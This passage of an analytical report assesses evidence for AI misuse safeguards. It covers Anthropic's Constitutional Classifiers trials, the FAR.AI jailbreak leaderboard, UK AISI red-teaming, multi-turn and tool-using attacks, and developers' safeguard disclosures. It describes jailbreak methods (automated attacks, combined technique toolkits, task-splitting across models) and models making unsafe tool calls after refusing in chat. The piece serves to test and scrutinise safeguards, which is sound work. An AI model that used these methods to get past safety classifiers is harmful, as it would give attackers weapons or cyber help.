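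The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for any commercial product. Sharma and colleagues then built a practical version for chemical weapons that raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computation. They tested it with automated prompts, which succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and less than 5% of the time with them. The thousands of hours of human effort went into testing the prototype, so quoting them alongside the low refusal rate wrongly combines results from two versions.

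Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports a later public demonstration, in February 2025. Over a week, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four people had by the end, one with a universal jailbreak and another with what Anthropic considered a borderline case. Participants had two advantages over real attackers. They got quick feedback from an automatic grader on whether an answer was good enough, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week. The questions had also changed since the first trial, so we can't tell from the two trials which difference let people through.

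A year later, in the successor paper *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared four systems, ranging from a rebuilt version of the old classifiers to a production-ready system. They counted a finding as high-risk if a single attack got answers to more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail the unguarded model gave.

| System | Attempts | High-risk findings | Findings per 1,000 attempts | Share of ordinary traffic refused |
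|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old classifiers, rebuilt | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads request and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The production version has the lowest rate of findings, but a single finding is weak evidence for ranking the systems. If it were no better than the old classifiers, 198,000 independent attempts would produce 3.7 findings on average, and there would be about a 12% chance of seeing one or none. The systems also guarded different Claude models, and the questions and rewards changed during the testing.

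The size of the drop in refusals depends on the baseline. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% in 2025 to 0.05% with the new system. Compared with the rebuilt old classifiers in the table, the drop is about a third. The saving in compute is less ambiguous. The new system adds roughly 1%, while the 2025 version added 23.7%.

A footnote to the two-stage version is the best evidence in the series that a claim must specify its attackers. No participant in the reward programme found a universal jailbreak, one that answered all eight questions at the required level of detail. But experts working outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the same system, with substantial effort and automated tools.

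*Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, a later paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a fully automated attack that succeeded against Constitutional Classifiers. It cost about $330 and took about 660,000 queries. The attack raised average scores on biological misuse questions that weren't used to develop it from 0% to 25.5%, and to 68% with some basic extra prompting. Anthropic confirmed that the result would have met its bounty programme's standard for a universal jailbreak.

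The $330 figure is misleading on its own because it leaves out months of research. Even with the institute's help, a researcher at a leading AI company needed several weeks to reproduce the attack. The institute also used accounts that were exempt from bans, and an ordinary account would probably have been banned after so many blocked requests. The experiment refutes a claim that the classifiers alone stop a skilled team, but not a claim that classifiers, monitoring and bans together stop novices. It would be relevant to the second claim if somebody published a working prompt.

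### Conversations

Many tests send the model one message and grade the reply, but real users can continue the conversation. *AutoAdv* (2025) reports that an automated attacker succeeded 35% of the time with one message and 86% with five. *MultiBreak* (2026) compares single messages with conversations that pursue the same harmful aims, and finds that attacks generally succeed more often as the number of turns increases.

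Conversations may succeed more often than single messages simply because five messages give the attacker five chances. *MT-JailBench* (2026) notes that one attack may beat another just by having a larger search budget. If single messages succeed 35% of the time and five separate attempts are independent, at least one succeeds with probability 1 − 0.65⁵, or about 88%, which is slightly more than the 86% for conversations. But the 88% is too high, because some requests fail on every attempt, so conversation may well have an effect of its own. To measure it, an experimenter would have to compare a five-message conversation with five fresh single messages.

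Under either explanation, testing only single messages understates the risk, because a real attacker gets both the extra chances and the conversation. If the extra chances are the cause, limiting the number of attempts would help, but if the model stops detecting harmful intent over a long exchange, it needs different training.

### Agents with tools

An AI agent's refusals in chat are a poor guide to what it does when it can send emails, run programs or change files through software tools. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) gave five models 384 harmful requests each, once in chat and again with tools available. The models refused between 44% and 76% of the requests in chat. With tools, each model made an unsafe tool call on between 11% and 54% of the requests it had refused in chat.

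Counting only refused requests keeps a model from scoring badly just because it refuses less in general. But models usually generate text partly at random, so a model may refuse a request once and accept it the next time, even in chat. Asking every chat question twice would show how much of the gap comes from chance.

*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing overall refusal rates under different conditions on AgentHarm, a collection of harmful agent tasks. Refusals fell when the model merely had tools available and fell further when its instructions told it to act, so the instruction to act accounts for only part of the drop.

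The effect also appears in models that process images. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) finds that models fail to refuse more often with tools than without them on three benchmarks. The paper suggests that the harmful request becomes less prominent as tool results accumulate. Repeating the original request and image just before the final answer restored some of the lost refusals, which is consistent with that explanation.

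These three studies measure the model's own refusals, so a hosted agent with good classifiers might do better, but the developer would have to test that. Sharma and colleagues say that their trial covered only a chatbot with preset questions and doesn't show what would happen in other settings.

### Fine-tuning and divided tasks

In all the experiments so far, the attacker leaves the model unchanged. An attacker who trains the model through a fine-tuning service can alter the layer of protection that makes it refuse. How much this matters depends on how much protection the other layers provide.

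Sharma and colleagues provide indirect evidence by running a sample of prompts from their first trial against different combinations of safeguards. The prompts succeeded about 16% of the time on a model without safety training and 14% on one trained to refuse. Adding an input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding an output classifier as well reduced it to 0.5%. The classifiers therefore provided nearly all the protection on these prompts, and a customer who trained away the refusals might have gained little as long as the classifiers stayed in place. However, the prompts came from people trying to get past classifiers, and nobody in the trial fine-tuned a model. A developer that relies mainly on refusal training could lose more of its protection to fine-tuning, and should test models that customers have retrained before extending its claim to them.

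It is harder to defend against attackers who divide a task into questions that each look harmless, the tactic OpenAI describes in its Astra system card. Wybitul (2025) points out in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* that a developer can't refuse all such questions without also turning away legitimate users.

Spreading the questions over several companies' models also undermines a common argument for good but imperfect safeguards. Sharma and colleagues argue that such safeguards can greatly reduce the danger of a process with many steps, because the attacker must succeed at each one. In their illustration, an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If a plan needs ten such answers and the chances are independent, the attacker gets all ten only 0.6% of the time.

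If the attacker can also take each unanswered question to a second company's model, which has the same 60% chance of answering, the chance of getting any one answer rises to 84%, and the chance of getting all ten rises to about 17%, even though the first company's safeguards work as well as before. The calculation probably overstates the gain, since a question that one model refuses is more likely to be refused by the other. Even so, a developer that bases its argument on the number of steps should say whether it assumes an attacker who uses only its own model.

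### Access by verified identity

Wybitul proposes handling these ambiguous questions by letting the permitted answers depend on who is asking. Classifiers would sort the model's outputs into risk categories, and the system would check whether the user holds the credentials for the output's category. The simplest version has two tiers. Anyone could get help with everyday questions and general programming. Help with advanced bioengineering, chemical synthesis and advanced cybersecurity would require an institutional email address and confirmation from the institution. The system would still refuse plainly harmful requests from everyone.

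Checking users' credentials could distinguish a nursing student from a poisoner who asks the same question. This is still a proposal that no experiment has tested, although Anthropic's verification programme for Mythos works on a similar principle. Wybitul expects credential checks to stop unverified users from splitting a harmful task into parts. They would do so only if the parts fall into a restricted category, and an attacker would look for parts that don't.

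When verified users get more access, a safeguard claim must specify the access tier. A detailed virology answer is a failure if an anonymous user gets it but normal service if a verified virologist does. Each tier therefore needs its own list of covered pathways and its own test. The tests also have to cover how people gain access to each tier, including how often the checks admit someone with a borrowed account or a false affiliation, and what a genuine employee with bad intentions could obtain. A red team that receives verified accounts from the developer does not test how people gain access.

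### Which routes attackers choose

An experimenter who assigns attackers to a route can show that a result does not carry over from one route to another, but not how many real attackers would take each route. In the Crucible records, for example, automated approaches succeeded far more often than manual ones, yet only 3–5% of users automated anything. That low share is not a strong reason for developers to worry less about automated attacks, because Crucible's users were solving challenges, and people with more at stake may choose differently. The share could also rise quickly once someone packages an attack so that others can run it without understanding it. Developers' own logs would be better evidence of which routes attackers take, though they undercount the routes that monitoring is worst at detecting.

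## Outside tests of deployed models

Most of the experiments so far used research defences, prototypes or models without their full safeguards. Outsiders have also attacked the products that companies sell, which is closer to what an insurer or a government wants to know about. Few of these tests are reported in enough detail for a reader to tell which safeguard claim they support or refute. The best exception is *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the nonprofit research group FAR.AI. It reports tests run in June and July 2026 on models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI (which makes Grok), and gives most of the procedure.

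### How FAR.AI built and filtered its attacks

Timm and colleagues collected 67 building blocks of jailbreaks, mostly from research papers, code repositories and online forums. They consist of 23 core strategies that carry the harmful request, 21 additions that strengthen a strategy, 17 ways of changing the form of the content and 6 fixed follow-up messages. The team rewrote most of them because companies patch prompts that circulate widely. More than 100 million combinations are valid, so the team tested two samples. A program assembled 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer chose another 500 by hand. Both samples spread the attacks roughly evenly over the 23 core strategies, which kept the red-teamer from just refining a single favourite.

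The attacks had to obtain answers to 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. Half ask for technical information with little innocent use, and outside experts reviewed these. The other half are less technical but plainly harmful. The experts partly disagreed about the technical requests on chemistry and explosives, where harmful and legitimate uses overlap more.

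Running every attack on every request would have taken too many resources, so the team filtered the attacks in stages, separately for each model and domain. An attack first had to succeed on at least 4 of 8 requests, then on at least half of 24 new ones. The team ran the remaining attacks on all 72 requests in the domain and counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 54 of them (75%). This filter loses few effective attacks, since one with an independent 75% chance of success on each request would fail the first stage only about 3% of the time.

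### What the attacks achieved

The counts below include every attack that was universal in at least one domain.

| Model | Found among 1,000 random attacks | Found among 500 expert-made attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

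Against Grok 4.5, 77% of one expert's attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6.3% of random attacks. But the expert's attacks did best in the same domains as the random ones (rank correlation 0.93 across the five domains of the two weaker models), so the expert seems to have exploited the same weaknesses more efficiently.

Asking the models directly for harmful help would have missed most of this. When the team sent each of the 360 requests ten times without a jailbreak, Grok 4.5 answered 15, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered only one, which makes Gemini look as safe as Sol on that test.

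The two models with no universal jailbreaks also seem to rely on different safeguards. Anthropic's system blocked all the plain requests to Fable 5 before the model generated anything. OpenAI's system blocked most of the biological and cyber requests to Sol but less than 3% of the chemical ones, and Sol itself refused the other chemical requests. A customer who trained away Sol's refusals might therefore weaken its protection in chemistry more than in biology. FAR.AI did not test this, so its finding of no universal jailbreaks in Sol does not extend to fine-tuned versions.

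None of the 1,000 random attacks worked on either model, so the 3/*n* rule gives an upper bound of about 0.3% on the share of combinations that work. In a space of 100 million combinations, up to 300,000 could still work. The leaderboard also scores only harmful requests, so a model that refused every request would tie for first place.

The dollar figures depend heavily on how they are calculated. The $58 for Grok 4.5 is an average that excludes the cost of building the toolkit. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives $24 for Grok's cyber domain alone. The full study has a more elaborate estimate of $206 for the same domain, which assumes that an attacker screens attacks cheaply and then pays to confirm that one is reliable. Without the screening, the estimate rises to $954. The models rank in the same order under each method, so the ranking is more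 trustworthy than any of the dollar figures.

### The automatic grader's mistakes

Three automatic graders, all based on a small OpenAI model, scored every answer. They rated how fully the answer complied, whether it addressed the request and how many of the expected harmful details it contained. An answer counted as a success only if it passed all three. To check the graders, FAR.AI's red-teamers labelled 600 attempts by hand. The graders had counted 2.3% of the failures as successes and missed 23.6% of the successes.

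Timm and colleagues conclude that they may have undercounted jailbreaks but that the comparison between models holds. The graders' misses matter more than this suggests, because an attack counts only if it reaches the 75% threshold. If the graders missed 23.6% of every attack's successes, an attack that worked on all 72 requests would score about 55, one more than the 54 it needs. At the 33% miss rate found in biology, the same attack would score 48 and not count.

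This could partly explain why the random search found no universal jailbreak for biology on any of the four models. It can't fully explain it, because ten expert-made attacks passed the biology threshold on an older model, Grok 4.3. Still, finding none is weaker evidence in biology than in cyber, where the graders missed only 11%.

How often the graders miss a success is unknown for Claude and GPT, because the hand-labelled sample of 100 attempts on an older model from each family contained no true successes in its final labels. The labellers first marked five GPT-5.5 answers as successes, all of which the graders had missed, but reviewers who couldn't see the earlier verdicts reclassified all five as failures. They reviewed only cases where the labellers and graders disagreed, so the review could reduce the number of disagreements but not increase it.

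### The claim that the study can support

FAR.AI's protocol supplies an entry for most of the seven slots in a safeguard claim, and the entries show how narrow the result is.

| Slot | What the test covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| A, attackers | People with FAR.AI's toolkit, combining techniques at random or from experience | Attackers who adapt to the model's responses |
| M, access modes | Chat requests through the programming interface | Agents with tools, fine-tuning services, vetted-user programmes |
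| P, covered pathways | Requests in five domains | Whether the answers are correct, or enough to cause harm |
| B, budget | 1,500 attacks per model | The cost of the toolkit, and longer searches |
| S, success criterion | At least 54 of 72 requests in one domain, by automatic grading | Attacks that unlock only a few dangerous answers |
| V, version | The model as offered in one week: from 29 June for Gemini, from 13 July for the other three | Any later change to the model or its classifiers |
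| e, highest chance of success | About 0.3% of random combinations, for the two models with none found | The chance that a particular attacker succeeds |

The most serious limitation is the lack of adaptive attacks, which broke many defences in the experiments by Nasr and colleagues. Timm and colleagues excluded them because a separate search against each live model would have cost too much at this scale. They say that adaptive methods can work especially well against the most robust models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. The $14,000 figure is therefore a lower bound for someone who searches the way FAR.AI did, and an adaptive attacker might pay less.

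Tests by the networking company Cisco suggest how much fixed attacks can miss. Cisco compared single messages with conversations in which the attacker adjusts to the replies, using 15 closed models. With conversations, the success rate rose from 2.19% to 11.16% on Claude Opus 4.5 and from 2.74% to 24.68% on GPT-5.4. Some of the rise may come from the extra chances a conversation gives the attacker. On three Amazon models, conversations succeeded less often than single messages. Cisco also found that the success rate of conversations on Grok 4.1 Fast was about 45 percentage points lower with reasoning mode on than with it off, so the version slot has to include the settings as well as the model's name.

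Readers can't repeat FAR.AI's test from the public report, which withholds details of the successful attacks. Governments, safety institutes, developers and established security researchers can request the full version. That is a reasonable compromise for this subject, and it lets a sceptical developer rerun the attacks.

### A standard that is easier to fail than to pass

Timm and colleagues also turned their test into the FAR.AI Minimal Standard for Safeguards. Under the standard, no known or easily discovered combination of the listed techniques should reliably obtain practical help with the five kinds of harm. They deliberately set the bar low. Several developers already use, and have publicly described, defences that they consider sufficient.

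A model that fails has at least one working universal jailbreak, which is a counterexample to any claim that its safeguards resist such attacks. The developer also can't claim that the protection is technically impossible, since competitors have it. A model that passes has resisted one collection of fixed attacks, and FAR.AI says in its announcement that this "is not a certificate of safety".

A developer whose model fails could still argue that the answers would mislead a real attacker, since FAR.AI did not check whether they were accurate. Timm and colleagues respond that earlier work found that jailbreaks make a model's answers worse, but newer research finds that this effect disappears in more capable models. A developer could also reply that its claim concerns novices, who don't have the toolkit. That reply is weak for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro because many of the toolkit's components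 are public, but it can't be dismissed without a test on novices.

The standard's wording is also vague without the test's numbers, because "reliably" could mean many things. Under the 75% rule, an attack that works on 53 of 72 requests doesn't count as reliable, though few people would find that result reassuring.

### How long experts need

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) measures safeguards by how long its experts take to break them. UK AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared two leading systems released six months apart. An expert got past the earlier system's safeguards against biological misuse in 10 minutes by finding and applying a publicly known jailbreak. Getting past the later system's safeguards took more than 7 hours and required a new universal jailbreak.

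The fortyfold increase comes from comparing one search on each of two unnamed systems. A lucky guess could have shortened either search considerably, and because the systems are unnamed, readers can't connect the result to any particular developer's claim. UK AISI also reports that the improvement is uneven. Some recent systems were still vulnerable to basic, widely available jailbreaks, and finding a jailbreak was often much easier outside biology. Across the models in a public competition, general capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attacks. UK AISI attributes the differences mainly to how much effort companies put into their defences.

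UK AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. The answers these jailbreaks produced were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards, which addresses the accuracy question FAR.AI left open. These results refute the claim that safeguards stop a skilled red team, at least for the systems UK AISI had tested. They don't measure how long a novice would need, although UK AISI expects it to be far longer.

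In May 2026, The New York Times reported in *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* that the institute's red team had obtained hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. Safeguards may still have improved since the 7-hour result, which concerned biology rather than cyber misuse and came when the testers had less experience. Davies, who leads the red team, says in *State of Jailbreaks* that attacks grow more sophisticated as defences improve. An hour of expert time may therefore achieve more in 2026 than in 2024, so a trend in hours understates how much the defences have improved.

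### Different results on the same model family

Tests of GPT-5.6 provide the clearest evidence that an outside test needs to specify its attacker. Penligent, a security vendor, reports that according to OpenAI's system card, UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. The jailbreaks kept working through long tasks in which the model used tools. OpenAI reproduced and blocked the attacks UK AISI reported, but the institute expected further work to find similar ones. A few weeks later, FAR.AI found no such jailbreaks on GPT-5.6 Sol, the family's most capable model.

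Both results can be correct. The institute's experts searched for new attacks, while FAR.AI ran fixed combinations of mostly known techniques. FAR.AI also sent only chat requests, and it tested Sol after OpenAI had fixed the reported attacks. Nobody has run either test under the other's conditions, so it isn't clear how much each difference affected the results.

The institute's result matters especially because OpenAI had concentrated on stopping universal jailbreaks. In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI says that serious cyber misuse takes dozens to hundreds of turns, and that an attacker who needed a separate jailbreak for each turn would face exponentially rising effort. That would be true if one failure ended the attempt, for instance through a ban, but if the attacker can retry the failed turn, the effort rises only in proportion to the number of turns.

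### Newer tests, up to December 2026

Later tests show how quickly these results go out of date. In July, F5 Labs (2026), part of a company that sells security products, gave Grok 4.3 a security score of 16.25 and Claude Sonnet 5 a score of 93.08. A later table in F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* puts Grok 4.7 High at 93.31, slightly above Claude Opus 5. Either Grok's safeguards improved greatly or F5's test became worse at finding their weaknesses. Running FAR.AI's protocol on Grok 4.7 would help to decide between these explanations. Until then, FAR.AI's July result for Grok 4.5 is poor evidence about Grok 4.7.

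Testers can also learn more when the developer lets them switch off some of the safeguards. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, compared versions of OpenAI's newest flagship that had the same underlying model but different safeguards. Given a set of requests about evading screening, the versions with full safeguards always refused, but an early version without the classifiers rarely did. The classifiers had been hiding a weakness in the model's own refusals. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in the set. A test of the finished product alone would have missed the weakness, and a single failure of the classifiers could then have exposed users to a model that rarely refused.

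A test run with all the relevant safeguards off measures only the capabilities those safeguards must restrain. UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports such a test, in which both models solved a simulated company network that nobody had deliberately made vulnerable. The result is not evidence about whether OpenAI has good safeguards, though it does make them more important.

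The published tests may also give too favourable a picture. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that non-disclosure agreements keep some vulnerabilities secret and that independent researchers may fear breaking a developer's usage rules. Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for developers before release, so he knows these restrictions first-hand but has an interest in loosening them.

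### Whether safeguards can stop sophisticated users

The security engineer Eric Rescorla argues in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, a working draft from July 2026, that it is "not practical to prevent model misuse by sophisticated users". He thinks safeguards on hosted models are modestly effective but that attackers keep finding ways around them. Sophisticated users can also run open models without restrictions, and these models are already good enough for many purposes. He therefore wants policymakers to concentrate on limiting the damage from misuse.

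Rescorla's argument is mostly compatible with FAR.AI's results for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol because they concern different attackers. FAR.AI showed that two companies can stop someone who combines known techniques without adapting them. Rescorla's argument is about more capable attackers, and UK AISI had broken every system it had tested, which supports his argument for that group.

Rescorla and OpenAI still disagree over some of the attackers that OpenAI names in its GPT-5.6 system card. Rescorla could accept one aim of OpenAI's cyber safeguards, which is to stop moderately skilled people with few resources from attacking poorly protected systems on a large scale. But OpenAI also wants to deny help to mid-tier states and criminal operations in three catastrophic scenarios, including a multi-billion-dollar intrusion into international banking systems. Rescorla considers this second aim impractical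 if those attackers count as sophisticated.

The published tests can't settle that dispute. A state could presumably assemble a team as skilled as the UK institute's and find a jailbreak within hours or days. It would then have to use the jailbreak for dozens or hundreds of turns without losing its accounts, and the figures for expert time don't measure how hard that is.

Rescorla's point about open models depends on how far they lag behind closed ones. He puts the historical lag of the best Chinese models, which include the leading open ones, at around six months to a year. In its 2025 report, UK AISI put the lag for open models in general at four to eight months. In July 2026, UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the cyber capability of Kimi K3, one of the strongest open models, and found that it trailed the leading closed models from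 the US. An attacker who switches to an open model for a task that needs the newest capabilities would therefore have to wait some months. UK AISI considers this delay useful because it gives defenders time to prepare. But safeguards on the newest model offer little protection against anyone who can run an open model if older models can already do the task.

The availability of other models also affects how a developer should calculate risk. Clymer and colleagues compare the safeguarded assistant with no assistant at all. If the baseline is instead the best open model, or a competitor's model that costs $58 to jailbreak, a new model may add much less harm and its safeguards may prevent much less. A developer that gives a figure for either should state which alternatives it assumes the attacker has.

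## What developers' published documents state

Outside testers can refute a safeguard claim only if the developer has written it down. Developers state these claims in safety frameworks (company-wide policies on dangerous capabilities), in system cards for individual models, and sometimes in separate reports that argue for one set of safeguards. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), a redacted version of an internal document, is one such report.

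### Anthropic's argument for its ASL-3 safeguards

AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is a set of requirements in Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. It applies when a model could significantly help people with a basic science background obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or when Anthropic can't rule this out.

The policy requires safeguards that make Anthropic "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" these abilities. Anthropic acknowledges that this phrase has several reasonable interpretations. It considers a precise numerical target difficult because nobody has solid statistics on weapons made with AI help. It therefore takes the phrase to mean that it must identify the likeliest routes to harm and put "significant obstacles" in their way. It rejects stricter readings that would require safeguards to cover every route or never fail.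 Anthropic is open about this choice, which is defensible. But Anthropic decided the meaning of a standard it has to meet itself, and outsiders have no way to measure whether an obstacle is significant.

Anthropic describes the attacker more specifically. It expects a non-expert to need dozens of answers over weeks or months. It provisionally excludes people who could get what they need in a short session, though it isn't confident about how likely such people are. It also expects its protection to be weaker against weapons made by approaches other than those it has focused on. An outsider therefore knows that some successful attacks wouldn't count against the claim, but can't always tell which, because Anthropic keeps the details of those approaches internal.

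Anthropic considers seven ways an attacker could get sustained help. It thinks the most likely is a highly effective universal jailbreak that anyone could find by searching the internet for terms such as "jailbreak". An attacker could also discover a jailbreak on their own, buy one on the black market, abuse an exemption granted to a vetted customer, steal the model's weights, use weights somebody else stole, or ask questions that look harmless.

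Anthropic rates these other six as unlikely, for reasons that vary in strength. For example, it argues that a privately discovered jailbreak would have to stay unknown to bounty hunters and to everyone who posts jailbreaks online. An outsider can examine this argument. For harmless-looking questions, Anthropic argues only that its classifiers "are designed to block" such attempts, which describes an intention but gives no evidence that the classifiers succeed.

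Anthropic expects a highly effective, publicly known jailbreak to be available on at most one day in every five to ten, or about 37 to 73 days a year. An outsider could check this by searching for jailbreaks every day and testing any they found, if "highly effective" had a clear meaning. Anthropic concedes that it is often unclear whether a jailbreak that makes the answers slightly worse still qualifies.

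The number is also reassuring only if Anthropic is right about the attacker it assumes. Losing the jailbreak would stop someone who needs two months of advice, but not someone who can get everything from fifty questions in an afternoon while it still works.

### The tests behind the argument

Anthropic's main evidence from human attackers is its public demonstration of February 2025. By Anthropic's estimate, the four participants who passed all eight questions each spent at least 33 hours, and 50 on average. After passing seven questions, they still needed at least three hours of active effort for the eighth, so knowing a jailbreak did not make the next question easy. But Anthropic ran the demonstration on earlier classifiers. It warns that the classifiers it deploys are smaller and designed to block fewer harmless requests, so they may be less robust.

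Anthropic also argues that jailbreaks make the model's answers worse. It scored each answer by counting details that the model often gives when it has no safeguards. On seven of the eight questions, passing jailbreaks averaged 59–75% of the unguarded model's score. On the other question, they scored slightly higher (4.8 points against 4.4), although Anthropic describes the unguarded scores as "consistently much higher". Anthropic notes that participants moved on as soon as an answer passed. Their scores therefore partly reflect the pass mark, and they might have obtained more detail if they had continued.

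For the classifiers it was about to release, Anthropic relied more on automated tests. In one test, it applied known jailbreak techniques to 25 harmful biology questions, producing about 10,000 examples, and the classifiers blocked 99.7% of them. The remaining 0.3% could still include a perfect universal jailbreak, which is what the safeguards are supposed to prevent. If the set consisted of 400 techniques, each applied once to every question, a technique that worked on all 25 questions would account for only 0.25% of the examples. Anthropic could rule out such a jailbreak by publishing the highest success rate of any single technique.

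A second test used prompts from people who had attacked an early version of the classifiers. The old system blocked 93.1% of these prompts, and the release candidate blocked 98.3%. As in OpenAI's comparison of Astra with its predecessor, the attackers had aimed at the older system, so the newer one had an advantage.

Anthropic's argument allows for some attacks getting past its classifiers, because the company also promises to repair the classifiers quickly. To test this, it split about 16,000 red-teaming prompts by date and trained a new classifier on AI-written variations of the earlier half. The attack success rate on the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%. Making the classifier took 30–40 minutes and evaluating it took an hour or two, though putting it into service can take days. The repair also raised the false alarm rate on one set of advanced biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%. This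 method works best on attacks that resemble earlier ones. Anthropic expects some future attacks to require entirely different defences, which could take weeks or months to build.

The Responsible Scaling Policy also requires Anthropic to specify in advance what evidence would show that the risk is within the accepted range. Anthropic lists things it will monitor, such as public jailbreaks, leaked credentials and the number of active red-teamers, but does not say what levels would count as failure. It promises to investigate and correct any meaningful change within 30 days. The figure of one day in five could serve as a failure level if Anthropic committed to treating it as one.

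### What bug bounties pay for

In 2025 Anthropic offered $1,500 to $26,000 for universal jailbreaks of its classifiers, paying more for jailbreaks that worked on more questions and produced better answers. It calculated that a skilled red-teamer who needed 50 hours to find a top-quality jailbreak would earn $520 an hour.

That rate applies to someone who succeeds. If the February 2025 demonstration had paid $26,000 to each of the four people who answered every question, participants as a group would have earned an average of about $28 an hour for their roughly 3,700 hours of work. Skilled security researchers can probably find better-paid work, so a lack of reports may be partly due to a lack of searching.

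Somebody might pay more for a jailbreak than Anthropic's bounty does, so Anthropic hires companies to monitor black markets and plans to consider higher payments if it finds such sales. The bounty would be better evidence if Anthropic regularly published how many people took part, how long they spent and what it paid them. These figures would also help readers interpret a month with few reports in Anthropic's HackerOne programme for Fable 5.

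### The uses that Fable 5's cyber classifiers cover

In July 2026, Anthropic published a much more detailed account of what one set of classifiers should block. The account sorts cyber work into four categories by how much the work helps attackers compared with defenders.

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Spyware, tampering with logs, hijacking internet traffic | Block all of it |
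| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorised break-in tests), escaping from a virtual machine | Block it until Anthropic can limit access to known good users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other models can find | Allow many requests but block "a large fraction" as a safety margin |
| Benign | Debugging, configuring firewalls, responding to incidents | Allow it; most blocks are mistakes |

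Anthropic excludes several activities from the scope of these classifiers, including cheating in computer games, solving captchas and getting Claude to reveal its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). A critic therefore can't count a leaked system prompt as a cyber failure.

The lists make the prohibited category fairly easy to test. An outsider could write requests for each of its nine groups of uses and count the useful answers. However, no single result would contradict what Anthropic has written about the low-risk category. If a request gets through, it may be one of the many that Anthropic allows, and if the classifier blocks it, Anthropic can attribute the block to its safety margin.

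Some boundaries also depend on facts outside the conversation. Phishing to deliver malware is prohibited, while social engineering without malware is out of scope. A user could ask for a persuasive email and attach malware later, and the classifier would receive only the email.

Finding a software flaw counts as high-risk if other widely available models can't easily find it, and low-risk if they can. To show that the classifiers failed, a tester would therefore have to try the same task on other models. A competitor's release can also move a type of flaw from one category to the other, even if Fable 5 hasn't changed.

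Anthropic's 2025 report used a fixed baseline, counting only the additional harm compared with a world in which attackers had only the tools of 2023. A fixed baseline keeps a claim equally demanding as other models improve. A baseline that moves as other models improve makes more sense for deciding what to block today, since refusing help that anyone can get elsewhere achieves little. But it also lets a developer meet its claim partly because its competitors have become less safe.

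### What OpenAI compares

OpenAI claims that Astra is more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer sequences of messages or actions. It bases this claim on offline tests and on internal and external jailbreak testing.

OpenAI also says it improved the classifiers for GPT-5.6, partly by adding some that check the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing a request) for cyber abuse. For Astra, it says it put more work into the model's own refusals and into recognising misuse across separate conversations.

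An improvement in one safeguard layer doesn't always carry over to the next model. SecureBio found a weakness in an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra, and OpenAI later fixed it. With the classifiers off, that early version refused requests about evading screening much less often than pre-release versions of GPT-6 Astra had.

### The disclosures compared

The table below compares Anthropic's two disclosures and OpenAI's documents on Astra against six elements of a checkable claim. "Partly stated" means the public text gives some of the information a tester would need.

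| Element | Anthropic, ASL-3 safeguards, May 2025 | Anthropic, Fable 5 cyber classifiers, July 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered pathways | Partly stated: four kinds of weapon, but "details of our threat models are internal only" | Stated: four lists of uses and a list of exclusions | Partly stated: three biology scenarios, with the details private |
| Attacker profile | Partly stated: "basic STEM backgrounds" and weeks to months of effort, with no limit on money | Absent: Anthropic sorts uses, not users | Partly stated: novices working with known pathogens, for the lower biology threshold |
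| Access modes | Partly stated: exemptions for vetted users, but arrangements at partner companies are "not shared externally" | Partly stated: "available globally for all users" | Partly stated: stricter refusals for higher-risk accounts |
| Evaluation protocol | Partly stated: more detail on older classifiers than on the deployed ones | Absent: a description of intended behaviour, with no test | Partly stated: AI-written cyber attacks on the model without its classifiers |
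| Success criterion | Partly stated: "the majority of questions within a domain", with no fixed quality for the answers | Partly stated: a draft scale for rating jailbreaks | Partly stated: in one test, no unsafe help in any of *n* attempts |
| Validity conditions | Partly stated: a review at least once a year | Partly stated: "current intended behavior", which may change | Partly stated: a named model and a dated card |

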